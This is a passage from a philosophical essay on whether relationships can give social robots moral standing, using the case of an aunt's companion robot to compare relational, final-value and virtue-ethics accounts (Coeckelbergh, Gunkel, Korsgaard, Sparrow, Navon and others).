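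The other possibility is that people give standing to one another. This arrangement is circular, but it can be stable, as it is with money. But if human standing consists only in mutual recognition, a community that refuses to recognise a stranger is not mistaken about him. *Dangerous liaisons* points out that people's moral responses are often mistaken, and it is hard to explain what they are mistaken about unless something besides recognition determines who counts.

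Coeckelbergh takes the danger seriously. He imagines someone under an authoritarian regime who has learned from propaganda that a group of people matter little. She then meets one of them, feels that she owes him something and begins to doubt what she was taught. Coeckelbergh argues that his four conditions might still protect the man even if she never accepts that he has direct standing. This is a sensible practical point, since a man in hiding benefits from being rescued whatever moral theory his rescuer holds.

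But some of the conditions help him more than others. The first is unreliable because her neighbours might applaud cruelty to him, and the third applies only if she and he share some valuable activity. Her empathy might be enough if it survives the propaganda. Her doubt gives her a better reason because it is about *him*, and it is well founded because he does matter.

Coeckelbergh offers two replies to the problem about human standing. First, he says that indirect standing is in addition to any direct standing, which he neither asserts nor denies. His arguments about robots then still hold, but only if humans have standing from some other source. Second, he says that humans don't need *absolute* direct standing. It may be enough to have a working view of human beings as creatures who feel and doubt, which people can revise as they learn more.

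Coeckelbergh thinks the second reply is worth developing, and he sees that it might eventually collapse the distinction between direct and indirect standing, since a thoroughly relational view would presumably consider both parties in every relation. If it did, critics could no longer say that relational duties to robots are indirect, but Coeckelbergh could no longer say that robots have indirect standing either. The nephew would still want to know whether he owes his duty to the robot or to his aunt. Coeckelbergh would also have to explain what there is to consider on the robot's side, given that he has described the relation as one-directional.

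### Relational continuity

More recently, Liu and Wang have proposed a model for measuring how much a robot matters within its relations. They find shortcomings in accounts that appeal to intrinsic properties, in relational ethics and in ethical behaviourism, which judges a robot by how it behaves. They recommend relational continuity as the primary standard instead, and say that moral judgement should depend on how irreplaceable a robot is in a network of social relations. Their model assesses how deeply the robot is embedded in people's interactions, how much people depend on what it does, and how strong their emotional connection with it is.

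The last two correspond closely to Coeckelbergh's third and second conditions. Liu and Wang's model includes nothing like his fourth condition, the only one that could benefit the robot itself. The aunt's robot would score well because it is part of her daily routine, it reminds her to take her tablets, and she is fond of it. But each score reflects what she would lose without the robot.

Irreplaceability adds something to the third condition. A nephew who swapped the robot for an equally efficient one would satisfy that condition, but he would still have taken away the one his aunt had spent six years with. Yet a thing can be irreplaceable to someone without anyone owing it anything. A widower's old phone, with his wife's last messages on it, could score highly on all three dimensions. Liu and Wang intend their standard for social robots, so they don't have to give the phone moral status,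 but they need a reason for the restriction, and the three dimensions don't supply one. If the reason is that a robot can respond to people and a phone can't, they have to explain what kind of response counts.

### How far the concession extends

Coeckelbergh's 2020 paper lends considerable support to critics who think relational accounts reduce to indirect duties. In it, he offers four arguments to show what the relational approach implies in practice. At least two are plainly about duties to other people, and another adapts one of Kant's. He recommends these arguments partly because they are less controversial than arguments for direct standing. Müller, who rejects the relational turn, also allows that robots might have *derived* moral status, and in 2023 Coeckelbergh linked this to his own notion of indirect status.

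Still, Coeckelbergh shows only that people *can* derive indirect duties from their relations with robots. He doesn't argue that relations can support only indirect duties, and he says his arguments don't rule out direct ones. He personally doubts that robots' intrinsic properties give them direct standing, but this leaves open whether people could owe duties to a robot because of their relation to it.

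Coeckelbergh wrote the paper without Gunkel, so Gunkel has never had to accept its definitions. They don't cite it in their 2025 chapter, where they still hold that the encounter itself obliges us to respond. If an encounter with the aunt's robot obliges her nephew in this way, his obligation doesn't have to come from her standing. Gunkel hasn't shown that it does oblige him, but he hasn't given up the claim.

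The concession therefore applies to one version of relationalism, on which a robot has standing because people value their relation with it. This is a serious loss for relationalism, because Coeckelbergh developed that version furthest into practical advice. The nephew can follow most of that advice and still believe that he owes the robot nothing.

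## Whether a relationship can make a robot matter for its own sake

Even if the nephew owes the robot nothing, he may have a reason to spare it that isn't about his aunt. Few people would light a stove with a dead poet's manuscript, even one that nobody owned or would miss, and their reason would be who wrote it. In their best answer to the critics, relationalists can use cases like this to argue that the robot's years with the aunt make it matter for its own sake, much as the poet's handwriting makes the paper matter. The aunt would then help explain why the robot matters, but the robot wouldn't matter for her sake.

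### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Philosophers have often treated value "in itself" and value "for its own sake" as the same thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) lists both phrases as ways of describing intrinsic value. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, argued that they belong to different distinctions:

- **Intrinsic or extrinsic:** does a thing have its value in itself, or does it get its value from something else?
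- **Final or instrumental:** do people value the thing for its own sake, or for the sake of something else?

Langton (2007) presents the distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic value as one about how things have value, and the distinction between ends and means as one about how we value things. The opposite of "intrinsic" is therefore "extrinsic", not "instrumental". A robot can get its value from a relation to people without being valuable only as a means. So when Lima and colleagues say that Coeckelbergh bases a robot's standing on its "extrinsic value to humans", it does not follow that the robot is only a means, although the phrase is easily read that way.

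Korsgaard argues that people choose some things, such as mink coats and beautifully enamelled frying pans, partly for their own sakes, but only because such things are also useful. People could value a companion robot in the same way. The aunt may treasure hers for its own sake, though she might never have come to do so if it had been unreliable with her tablets.

Korsgaard also argued that a thing can have extrinsic final value because its value comes from our interest in it. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) accept that some final value is extrinsic but reject this argument for it. People made the rules of chess, but whether a move is legal under those rules depends on the position on the board. In the same way, human preferences might confer value on a thing because of features that are entirely its own. That value would have a human source but would still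 be intrinsic, because it would be grounded in the thing itself.

If the aunt's affection merely confers value on the robot, then the robot is valuable for whatever she loves about it, such as its chirp, and its properties are still what make it valuable. To avoid this, defenders of relational accounts have to include the relation itself among the facts that make the robot valuable.

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen add that when we act for a thing's own sake, our reasons can include its features but not our desires for it. So the nephew isn't acting for the robot's sake if he spares it because his aunt wants him to, but he may be if he spares it because it kept her company through the winter after her husband died. This version relies more on what happened between the aunt and the robot than on how anyone perceives it, so it differs somewhat from what Coeckelbergh and Gunkel have said.

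### Princess Diana's dress

Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen offer a dress that belonged to Princess Diana as an example of extrinsic final value. A copy could have the same cloth and cut, but the original is valuable just because it was hers.

One objection is that people value the dress as a means of feeling connected to Diana. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen allow that a wish for connection may help cause this attitude, but they deny that this makes the attitude instrumental, because Diana's admirers don't simply find the dress useful. They compare the dress with John O'Neill's example of a wilderness that is valuable because no human has touched it, and that would keep its value for us even if we could never go there.

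Diana's dress is a better example for relationalists than the pupfish or the Grand Canyon. Somebody made it, it has no good of its own, and its value rests on its connection with a particular person. An identical robot in a warehouse is like the copy of the dress, because it has no history with anybody. The dress has kept its value since Diana's death, so a robot could presumably keep this kind of value after its owner's death.

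Some philosophers reply that only states of affairs can have final value. On their view, to call the dress valuable is to say that it is good that a dress which belonged to Diana exists. This would help the critics of relationalism, who could say that the valuable state in the robot's case is that the aunt has her companion, which is largely a fact about her life. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen think this reduction gets the explanation backwards, because if it is good that the dress exists, that is because the dress is valuable. They also doubt that people who want to preserve the dress think it makes the world better.

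They suggest that the reduction is tempting because philosophers often understand valuing as preferring or promoting, which people do with states of affairs. But people also cherish and protect things, and the aunt cherishes the robot itself, not the fact that it exists.

The example remains controversial. *The pen, the dress, and the coat* (2016) argues that Diana's dress, Korsgaard's example of a mink coat and Shelly Kagan's example of Abraham Lincoln's pen cannot have final value. Michael Zimmerman raises a narrower doubt, asking why a stamp's rarity should make it valuable for its own sake when its usefulness for sending letters, which is just as relational, doesn't. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen call this a fair worry and leave it to a fuller theory of what is valuable.

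Relationalists face the same worry, since the robot has provided the aunt with company much as the kettle has provided her with tea. So the example of the dress shows at most that a relation *can* give a thing final value, and relationalists still have to argue that companionship does.

Diana's dress would be an ordinary dress if she had not mattered to anyone, and the robot's value likewise depends on the aunt mattering. But this doesn't make the aunt the beneficiary of care for the robot, any more than it makes Diana the beneficiary when a curator keeps her dress out of the sun.

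### Mattering without being wronged

Suppose the nephew inherits the dress and cuts it up for dusters. Many people would be appalled, but hardly anyone would say he had wronged the dress.

A 2009 blog post, *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness*, adds a distinction to Korsgaard's that helps explain this. People value a memento for its own sake because it connects them to someone they care about. Something valued for its own sake may be of "ultimate concern", meaning that our reasons to look after it hold on its behalf, or it may only contribute value to something larger.

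"For its own sake" can therefore mean two things. A curator who preserves a dress for its own sake doesn't treat it merely as a means. A vet who treats a dog for its own sake also acts on the dog's behalf, and could explain how the treatment benefits the dog.

Moral standing seems to need the second meaning. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *The Grounds of Moral Status*, Agnieszka Jaworska and Julie Tannenbaum say that a thing has moral status if it matters morally, to some degree, for its own sake. Their example is an animal whose suffering we have reason to avoid for the animal's own sake. The 2013 version also included in the definition that others can wrong the thing. The later version makes the ideas of wronging a thing and owing it something essential only to non-utilitarian theories.

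A utilitarian could therefore give the robot moral status without holding that anybody owes it anything. But she would do this by counting its welfare along with everyone else's, and a dress has no welfare. On the non-utilitarian approach, people have reasons to promote a being's well-being or to respect something else about it, such as its autonomy. A dress has no autonomy either, and belonging to Diana doesn't give it any.

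### Whether the robot has a good of its own

Kant held that we can owe duties only to a being with a will. If that meant a will the being can already exercise, it would exclude babies as well as dogs. A weaker requirement is that the being have a good of its own, so that things can go better or worse for it, as they do for a baby who is fed or goes hungry. A stricter version adds that the being must have a point of view, so that what happens can matter *to* it. A mouse has both, while a tree perhaps has only a good of its own.

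The robot does have a good in a thin sense, since it works better when it is clean and dry. Torrance (2013), in *Artificial Consciousness and Artificial Ethics*, points out that a lawnmower can "suffer" in this sense if someone runs it on the wrong fuel. But this kind of good depends on what people want the machine for. If the company started selling the same robot to hardware shops for customers to test hammers on, a robot would be doing well when it broke in a way customers found satisfying. By contrast, a breeder who raises mice to feed to snakes doesn't make being eaten good for the mice.

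A relationalist could look for the robot's good in the relationship. Friendships can go well or badly, so perhaps the robot does well when its friendship with the aunt does. But when the aunt's friendship with her neighbour goes well, this is good for the neighbour because she enjoys it or because it is part of the life she wants. If the robot enjoys nothing and wants nothing, its friendship with the aunt can be good only for the aunt. A relationship can add to the good of a being that already has a good of its own, but it is hard to see how it could give such a good to a thing that lacks one.

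Torrance argues for looking at what a being can experience. He imagines a robot gardener that behaves as if it is in distress whenever its owner berates it for a badly mown lawn. A realist holds that there are correct answers to whether the robot is really in distress and whether it is all right for her to treat it this way, even if nobody can find them. A social-relationist, Torrance's term for someone with a view like Coeckelbergh's or Gunkel's, holds that the answers emerge from the attitudes society develops towards robots, and that there is no further fact for society to get wrong.

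Torrance is a realist about both questions and connects them through well-being. Conscious experiences often feel good or bad, so a conscious creature can be satisfied or suffer, and he considers how our actions affect these states central to ethics. He cites Peter Singer's example that kicking a mouse along the road makes it suffer, whereas nothing we do to a stone affects its welfare.

Torrance defends realism by imagining a convention, centuries from now, where intelligent machines debate whether humans are conscious. Some delegates argue that there is no fact of the matter. Torrance thinks most humans listening in would disagree, because few facts could be plainer than that we feel pleasure and pain. He argues that we ought to be realists about machine consciousness if the machines ought to be realists about ours.

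This is a good argument about the first question. It is less decisive about the second, because someone could accept that the gardener's distress is a plain fact and still think that society determines how much it matters. Torrance acknowledges that some people may separate the two questions. But even realism about the first question is awkward for a relationalist. If the gardener really suffers, a society that has decided to treat it as a tool is doing something terrible to it without knowing.

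Society could also make the opposite mistake and spend resources on vast numbers of machines that need nothing. Torrance doubts that the social-relational view can account for either error. He judged it nearly certain that the machines of his day had no experiences, so he thought only the human in a relationship with such a machine could care about the other.

He still considers relationships. One of the eleven conditions he proposes for assessing whether an artificial agent is conscious is whether it deals fluently with people in social situations. Others include the structure of its "brain" and whether it maintains itself by exchanging energy with its surroundings. So the aunt's years with her robot might be a small part of the evidence that it has a good of its own, but they wouldn't give it one.

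In *Rights for Intelligent Robots?*, Mosakas (2024) holds that moral status requires consciousness, which he connects to both sentience and sapience (roughly, feeling and higher thought). He rejects relations as the sole basis for moral consideration but explores a hybrid approach. Separately, he argues for protecting humanlike and animal-like robots on indirect grounds.

Consciousness is more plausibly required for being owed something than for mattering for its own sake. Diana's dress is not conscious but may well have final value, so it would be a counterexample to the consciousness requirement if final value were enough for moral status. But if having moral status means that others can wrong the thing, the dress supports Mosakas, because no one can wrong a dress.

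The dead look like a harder case, because many people think we can wrong a dead man by breaking a promise we made to him on his deathbed. But he cared, when we made the promise, whether we would keep it, whereas a robot that has never been conscious has never cared about anything.

### Duties that come with a special relationship

Even a relationalist who rejects all of this faces a further problem. Jaworska and Tannenbaum say in their Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article that the reasons a being's moral status gives are impartial, so they apply to every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian. A father shares with everyone the reason not to kill his child that comes from the child's moral status, and he has at least one more reason because he is the child's father. It may be worse for him to kill his own child than a stranger's, but this doesn't mean his child has a higher status.

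The child would keep her moral status without her father, but if the robot has no inner life, it is unclear what status it would keep without the aunt. Barrow quotes Jaworska and Tannenbaum's verdict that such accounts describe only "particular agents' reasons" and don't truly offer an account of moral status, and he applies it to relationalists. The aunt may have reasons of loyalty to the robot, but her nephew loathes it and has no such relationship with it. His reason to spare it comes from her relationship with it, so his duty looks indirect.

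A relationalist might reply that moral status is just a construct that sums up different people's reasons and dispositions, a possibility Barrow reports from an earlier paper by Mosakas. Barrow answers that this doesn't fit Gunkel's aims, because Gunkel asks whether robots *ought* to have rights. Barrow seems right, since we can't conclude from a summary of how people are disposed to act that the nephew's disposition is wrong.

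Diana's dress suggests a better reply. Its connection with her gives everybody a reason not to cut it up, including people who never cared for her. So the final value a thing gets from a relationship can give reasons to people outside the relationship. The robot's history with the aunt might then give a reason to her nephew, and even to the Martian.

This reply gives relationalists reasons that apply to everyone, but not duties that anyone owes to the robot. A mother does owe special duties to her son, but they bind only her, and he had moral status independently of them. Relationalists need duties that everyone owes to the robot, and neither example shows how a relationship could create them.

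Contractualism might offer a way to combine the two. Contractualists derive moral rules from what people could reasonably agree to. Jaworska and Tannenbaum report that several contractualists think a person may reject any agreement that gives too little status to her children or to others she cares about, including people with severe cognitive impairments. The aunt could likewise reject any rules that left her robot unprotected. If everyone else accepted her objection, the resulting rule would bind everyone, including her nephew.

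However, philosophers disagree about whether such bargains create reasons to protect these beings for their own sake. The question may not matter much for a child with a severe impairment, because other arguments could show that she counts. But the robot's protection would depend entirely on the bargain, which the others would have agreed to in order to satisfy the aunt.

### Jecker on wronging a robot

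The bioethicist Nancy Jecker argues in her essay "Can We Wrong a Robot?" that we can. One case that raises the question is kicking a robot pet down the stairs. According to the University of Washington's *Social robots deserve our appreciation, bioethicist says*, she accepts that androids and robot pets may lack consciousness and that nothing special about them compels us to respect them. But she suggests that people's relationships with social robots might be highly valuable, which could justify treating the robots with respect as contributors to those relationships. She grants that industrial robots and self-propelled vacuum cleaners are simple instruments.

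Jecker's argument draws on the kind of value the dress has, but many kinds of things can contribute to a relationship. A telephone contributes a great deal to a friendship between people who live far apart, and neither friend wrongs the telephone by dropping it. Jecker could reply that the telephone only connects the friends, whereas the robot is one of the two parties. The aunt could replace her telephone and keep her friend, but if she lost the robot, she would lose the relationship too. That difference is real, but a child who lost her blanket would also lose her relationship with it. To show that the nephew wrongs the robot, Jecker needs it to be a party in a fuller sense, with something of its own to lose.

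She also compares robots to a majestic mountain and a starry sky, and draws on the reverence that Sherpas show for the Himalayas. People value these things without using them, which makes them good examples of final value, but they do less to show that we can wrong a robot. Climbers who leave rubbish on a summit behave badly, but it is doubtful that they wrong the mountain.

Jecker's other example, Shinto, might support the stronger claim. In Shinto, spirits or gods inhabit all things, including those that Westerners consider inanimate. If a spirit lives in the aunt's robot, there may well be someone for her nephew to wrong. But then the robot would have standing because of the spirit in it, which is a fact about the robot rather than about its relationship with the aunt.

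Jecker adds that if we see robots only as tools or slaves, "we do ourselves a disservice" by closing off valuable relationships with them. That may be true, but it gives people a reason to change their attitude for their own benefit, so critics who suspect that the robot's standing ultimately serves human beings could quote the remark in support.

### Owing as a social practice

Some relationalists might reply that this misunderstands owing. On their view, owing consists in the practices by which people hold one another to account, such as demanding an apology, paying compensation and letting someone off, and isn't a further fact behind them. Köhler compares relational accounts of moral standing to P. F. Strawson's account of responsibility, on which to be responsible is to be a proper target of attitudes such as resentment. By analogy, being owed something would consist in being a proper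 recipient of apologies and compensation.

Organisations have legal rights and can own property and make contracts, as *Who Wants to Grant Robots Rights?* notes, so this isn't absurd. Suppose the aunt's housing association opened a bank account in the robot's name and appointed a trustee to manage it. If the nephew dented the robot, he would owe eighty pounds to its account, and only the trustee could release him from the debt. The duty would now seem to be owed to the robot, with the trustee able to waive it on the robot's behalf, much as a guardian may for a baby.

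If the robot's history with the aunt also gave it final value, it would seem to meet both conditions for direct standing, mattering for its own sake and being owed something.

But a museum could do the same for Diana's dress. It could give the dress a bank account and make the curator its trustee. A thief who tore the dress would then owe it money, and the dress would still matter for its own sake, but it would still be very odd to say that he had wronged it. This is because the two conditions are unrelated. The thief owes the money because of the museum's rules, and the payment doesn't benefit the dress. At most, it funds repairs that please people who care about the dress.

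The trustee of a child's trust fund has to work out what would be good for the child, and could get this wrong even while following every word of the trust deed. A robot's trustee could go wrong only by breaching the deed or failing to serve other people's interests. So a practice can establish that something is owed to the robot without making it matter to the robot whether it receives it.

A relationalist who thinks moral status just is whatever people's acts establish can deny that anything is missing. He must then accept that the thief wrongs the dress, once the museum and everyone else have treated it for long enough as something they owe duties to. That position is consistent, but few people will find it easy to believe.

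### Duties owed to nobody

If a relationship can give Diana's dress final value, perhaps it can give a robot final value too. A relationship can certainly give people duties concerning the robot, and these need not all be indirect in Svoboda's sense. If the nephew should spare the robot because it is valuable for its own sake, his duty doesn't derive from anything he owes his aunt, and he could still have it even if she told him to go ahead. The duty may not be owed to anyone. The critics are therefore wrong if they claim that every duty based on a relationship with a robot must be a duty to people.

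However, a relationship alone doesn't make the robot something the nephew can owe a duty *to*. For that, the robot would need a good of its own, and probably a point of view. If it had them, its relationship with the aunt could give her special duties to it, as a mother has to her son. But the nephew would already owe it something, even without a relationship.

A duty that rests only on final value may also be weak. Nobody would let a visitor freeze to save Diana's dress, and the aunt's robot is far less famous. If six years in her kitchen give the robot final value, then her husband's forty years of sitting in his armchair give the armchair final value too. Perhaps the armchair deserves some respect, but most families eventually throw such chairs away.

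## Virtue arguments compared with relational ones

A virtue ethicist can object to the nephew's hammer without deciding whether the robot matters at all, because she looks at him instead. In outline, her argument runs:

1. Smashing the robot expresses a certain trait in the nephew, or helps to form it.
2. That trait is a vice, such as cruelty.
3. So smashing the robot is wrong, or at least shameful, whatever the robot is like.

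"Wrong" and "shameful" aren't equivalent. A man who sits at home gloating over a colleague's illness has something to be ashamed of, though it is hard to name anyone he wrongs. Every indirect duty is owed to someone, so showing that the nephew's conduct is shameful isn't enough to show that he has an indirect duty. The virtue ethicist must add that he owes it to somebody, perhaps himself, not to be cruel.

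### Causing a vice and showing one

The first step contains two claims. One is that smashing the robot will make the nephew crueller. Robert Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, prefers not to rely on such causal claims. Researchers have argued for decades about whether violent films and games make people violent, and Sparrow expects neither side to persuade the other. He relies on the other claim, that cruelty to a robot can show that someone is cruel even if it doesn't affect their later behaviour.

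Sparrow begins with a 2015 video in which a man kicks Spot, a robot dog from Boston Dynamics, to show that it can keep its balance. Many viewers felt sorry for it or called the kick cruel. For readers who don't mind the video, he adds imaginary cases. In one, a man flies into a rage and beats a lifelike robot dog with a baseball bat while it cowers and cries. In another, an owner speaks politely to his white robot butler but swears at his black one and beats it. In a third, someone builds a robot that looks like a former partner and sexually assaults it, and the partner never finds out.

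The case of the butlers is especially persuasive because we can see racism in a robot's owner without thinking that the robot has a race. He shows his contempt for black people in how he treats the robot.

But if smashing the robot only shows a cruelty that the nephew already had, it is unclear why he should refrain, since refraining would hide the cruelty without removing it. Sparrow can answer that vices consist partly in characteristic thoughts, emotions and fantasies, so that enjoying the robot's apparent pain is itself cruel as well as a symptom of cruelty.

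That gives the nephew a reason not to indulge the enjoyment, but it doesn't make every use of the hammer wrong. If he only wants to stop the chirping at six in the morning, he may be selfish towards his aunt without being cruel.

In *Sympathy for Dolores*, Cappuccio, Peeters and McDonald (2019) argue that abusing a robot both reveals a defect in the abuser's character and strengthens it. They admit that long-term studies of people living with robots are lacking, so their claim that abuse strengthens the defect depends heavily on their account of how habits form.

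### Sparrow's asymmetry

Sparrow thinks kindness to a robot isn't real kindness, even if cruelty to a robot can be real cruelty. He imagines someone who pats her robot dog every day, takes it for "walks" and gives it "treats", and he finds nothing to admire. He hadn't tested how many people agree, though audiences at his talks often seemed to.

He offers two explanations. The first is that success matters more to virtue than to vice. Attempted murder is nearly as bad as murder, but trying and failing to help is worth much less than helping. If the attempt had no chance of succeeding, we may even doubt that the person meant to help.

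The second explanation comes from Aristotle, who held that every virtue requires practical wisdom, which includes knowing how the world works. A person with practical wisdom would know that a robot can't benefit from kindness, but vice doesn't require such wisdom.

Sparrow allows that someone who winces when a man kicks the robot Spot may be feeling for real dogs, and that the wince would then be evidence of a kind disposition. Someone who reasonably mistakes a robot for a real dog might also be kind in helping it. The aunt knows she is stroking a robot, so neither exception obviously covers her. On Sparrow's view, stroking it every day is at best morally neutral.

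Coeckelbergh (2021), in *Does kindness towards robots lead to virtue?*, replies that vice needs knowledge too, since nobody can be deliberately cruel without some idea of what hurts. This is right, but the asymmetry remains. The nephew knows what hurts living things and the aunt knows what pleases them, but according to Sparrow she lacks a recipient who can benefit.

Coeckelbergh also argues that people could practise kindness on robots, much as pilots practise in simulators. Sparrow doesn't deny that someone might become kind this way, but he denies that the practice is already kindness. Similarly, a pilot in a simulator is training, as Coeckelbergh says, but she isn't flying a plane.

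Coeckelbergh also objects that Sparrow sets the standard of knowledge too high. If a single false belief prevented virtue, hardly anyone could be kind to an animal. Sparrow can reply that only some false beliefs matter, above all the belief that the recipient can benefit. This restriction seems reasonable, but it means that a robot's properties determine whether anyone can be kind to it.

A relationalist has no obvious reason to accept the asymmetry. If people's responses help give a robot its standing, the aunt's years of care are as much a response to the robot as her nephew's violence would be.

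### Whether cruelty needs a victim

Sparrow himself says that robots are not appropriate objects of either kindness or cruelty because they feel nothing, so it is puzzling how smashing one could be cruel.

His comparison with attempted murder doesn't solve the puzzle. A man who stabs a heap of pillows in the dark has attempted murder if he believes that his rival is asleep under the blanket, but not if he knows they are pillows. If the nephew is convinced that the robot feels nothing, he is like the man who knows he is stabbing pillows.

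A better answer appeals to what the nephew enjoys. If he hits the robot because he likes to see it flinch, he takes pleasure in what looks like suffering, whether or not he believes that anything suffers. This attitude can be cruel even without a victim. But people can take the same attitude to a film or a novel, and Sparrow accepts that enjoying representations of unethical behaviour is unethical. To avoid condemning everyone who enjoys a fictional villain, Sparrow would have to distinguish enjoying a story that contains cruelty from enjoying the cruelty itself.

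This answer borrows something from the properties approach, because we can't explain what is cruel about the nephew's pleasure without mentioning suffering, which only a sentient being can undergo. But the virtue ethicist needs only the *concept* of suffering. She doesn't have to claim that this robot can suffer, any more than she has to claim that the black robot butler has a race.

Sparrow's verdict on kindness depends more on the robot's properties, since it requires the claim that the robot can't benefit. Coeckelbergh objects that people turned to virtue ethics to avoid such claims. He also suspects Sparrow of judging robots by their properties while judging the treatment of animals by human character. But Sparrow can apply the same test to both, because a dog can benefit from kindness and, as far as anyone knows, a robot can't. So a virtue ethicist can condemn the nephew's cruelty without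 inspecting the robot, but needs some view of what the robot is like to decide whether the aunt is kind.

A relationalist might say that the nephew is cruel because he ignores a demand the robot makes on him. But ignoring an alarm clock's demand isn't cruel, and the difference seems to be that the robot appears to mind. *Empathizing and Sympathizing With Robots* (2022) argues that when we empathise or sympathise with something, we engage with it as an "experiencing Other" and owe it at least minimal moral consideration.

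The first part of this explains well why people find it cruel to hit a robot but not a nail. But it also relies on the concept of experience, which comes from the properties approach. The explanation is enough to accuse the nephew of a bad attitude but not to show that he wrongs the robot, because engaging with something as if it had experiences doesn't give it any.

### Recognition between owner and robot

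Virtue ethicists also have to explain why smashing a companion robot should reflect on someone's character more than scrapping a car does. Cappuccio and colleagues answer with social recognition theory, which explains social relationships through how people acknowledge one another and assign one another roles. The robot greets the aunt and appears to know her, and she responds with habits she formed among people, which a car doesn't engage in the same way.

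Cappuccio and colleagues worry most that owning a robot may foster a sense of entitlement. A robot that obeys every order without requiring respect in return puts its owner in the position of a master, even if the owner has done little to deserve authority. They also describe a paradox in the design of social robots: companies encourage owners to see a robot as someone but sell it as a tool.

Cappuccio and colleagues want robots to count as moral patients, things that people can treat rightly or wrongly. Yet they say that the obligations are not necessarily *towards* the robots, and that mistreating a robot is bad for the human user. They deny that this makes their account indirect and anthropocentric, arguing that the moral significance arises in the relationship and doesn't presuppose human superiority. This answers the charge of human chauvinism, but the duty still looks indirect on Svoboda's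 definition, since it is most naturally read as one the user owes to himself.

One objection is that a sensible owner knows the robot is a machine and can treat it accordingly. One virtue-based reply is that habits form largely below the level of explicit belief, and that people who train themselves to suppress sympathy for lifelike robots may lose some of their empathy. On this view, parents who have to get rid of a child's robot pet should do it gently, perhaps with a funeral.

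But they excuse a worker whose job is to dismantle old robots or kick new ones to test their balance, because he has never had a social relationship with the robots. This is awkward for the causal half of their argument, since kicking lifelike machines all day seems like the kind of routine that forms habits.

In the conference talk *Virtuous social robots, value creation, and social recognition theory*, Cappuccio considers how robots could acquire non-instrumental value through the relationship between creators and their creations. That would make robots more like Princess Diana's dress, but it would leave open whether anyone owes them anything.

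### Practices and servants

Coeckelbergh has tried to make virtue ethics more relational. He adopts the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre's idea that people acquire virtues in practices, which are shared activities with a history and their own standards of excellence. He also adopts the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's idea that society shapes how people move as well as how they think. A boy who kicks a robot may have learned to kick things at home or at his football club. Coeckelbergh describes such behaviour as a performance that the boy's surroundings have helped to choreograph, so they are partly at fault, although the boy remains responsible.

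This usefully corrects accounts that treat character as a private possession. But most of the relations that explain the boy's vice are between people. Coeckelbergh presents the argument as a case for *indirect* standing, and he locates the wrong of abusing a robot in the abuser and the practice. A virtue account can thus be thoroughly relational about how people acquire their character without implying that they owe a robot anything.

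*The Virtuous Servant Owner* (Navon, 2021) separates virtue and relational views more sharply. Navon calls an approach "quasi-moral" if it applies moral norms to how people treat a robot that has no moral status of its own. He contrasts this with the relational approach, which treats the robot as a "quasi-other". He takes the quasi-moral approach and says that people have duties with regard to robots, not to them.

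Navon's model is the medieval Jewish philosopher Maimonides, who accepted that the law of his time allowed slavery but urged masters to treat their slaves much better than it required, by feeding them first, speaking to them calmly and listening to their complaints. Navon rejects human slavery but thinks a robot's owner should follow a version of this advice, by saying "please" and "thank you" and never shouting at the robot or hitting it. He also thinks that calling the robot a servant should remind the owner that it isn't a friend. He would rule out the role of companion altogether, so he would disapprove of the aunt's arrangement, but he would also object to her nephew hitting the robot with a hammer.

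Some of Maimonides's reasons don't apply to robots. He quotes Job, who asks whether the same God did not form both master and servant in the womb. This shared origin is a fact about the servant, and it supports a duty *to* him. The reasons that apply more easily to robots are about the master. He should be compassionate and imitate God's mercy, and he will receive mercy if he shows it. Navon says that owners should treat the robot as an end, but he also doesn't think switching it off is anything like killing. So he can only mean that they should behave *as if* it were an end.

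The table compares these views with Gunkel's account of the encounter. Where an author doesn't name an addressee, the entry gives the most natural one.

| View | Ground | Beneficiary | Addressee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparrow on cruelty | The attitude that the act shows | Nobody has to benefit | None needed |
| Cappuccio and colleagues | The habits that a quasi-social relationship engages | The user and the people he deals with | The user himself |
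| Coeckelbergh on practice and habit | The user's character and the practice that shaped it | The user and others in the practice | The user or other people |
| Navon | The owner's virtue | The owner and other people | The owner himself, or God |
| Gunkel on the encounter | The demand the robot makes | The robot, if it has a good | The robot |

### Looking at the other

An old objection to virtue ethics is that it makes people focus on their own character when they should focus on others. For example, a man who sits with his widowed neighbour in order to become more compassionate is thinking about himself rather than her.

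A virtue ethicist can answer that a compassionate man would think about the neighbour, and that only a philosopher describing the visit needs to mention his character. The critic may then say that the reason for the visit, too, is the neighbour's loneliness rather than the visitor's virtue. The virtue ethicist can agree, since responding to someone's loneliness is part of compassion.

Sparrow's account of kindness fits this answer, because he thinks kindness requires a recipient who can benefit. Coeckelbergh thinks so much attention to the recipient is difficult to reconcile with an ethics centred on agents. But it is hard to see how kindness could be a virtue if kind people didn't care whether they were helping.

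Coeckelbergh adds that, on relational and Levinasian views, centring ethics on agents and their actions is itself morally problematic. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh also count virtue ethics among the standard theories that derive what we ought to do from what is the case. Sparrow's argument fits this description, except that the facts relevant to cruelty are about the agent, not the robot.

Whether relational views do better than virtue ethics depends on what "starting from the other" means. A virtuous nephew might start from the other too, if that only means thinking about the robot as he puts down the hammer. If it means that his reason for putting it down comes from the robot, most relational accounts don't start from the other either. When a nephew spares the robot because his aunt's housing association counts it as a member of the household, his reason comes from the association. Relationalists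 who base standing on appearances or declarations are therefore open to the objection they raise against virtue ethics. Gunkel's Levinasian account avoids the objection, but only if the robot really does make a demand.

If a worker dismantles robots without malice or pleasure, a virtue ethicist has little to reproach him with. A relationalist who bases standing on actual relationships can excuse him too, since he has no relationship with the robots. But a Levinasian can't excuse him just because he feels nothing, because he might have missed a demand that one of the robots made on him.

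## Relational accounts that reach beyond human responses

If a worker can miss a demand that a robot makes on him, something other than his own response must make the demand real. Gunkel doesn't say what that is, but other relationalists have looked for it in what the robot does in the relation. If they find it, human perception alone doesn't decide a robot's moral standing, and critics lose their premise for arguing that relational accounts are really about people.

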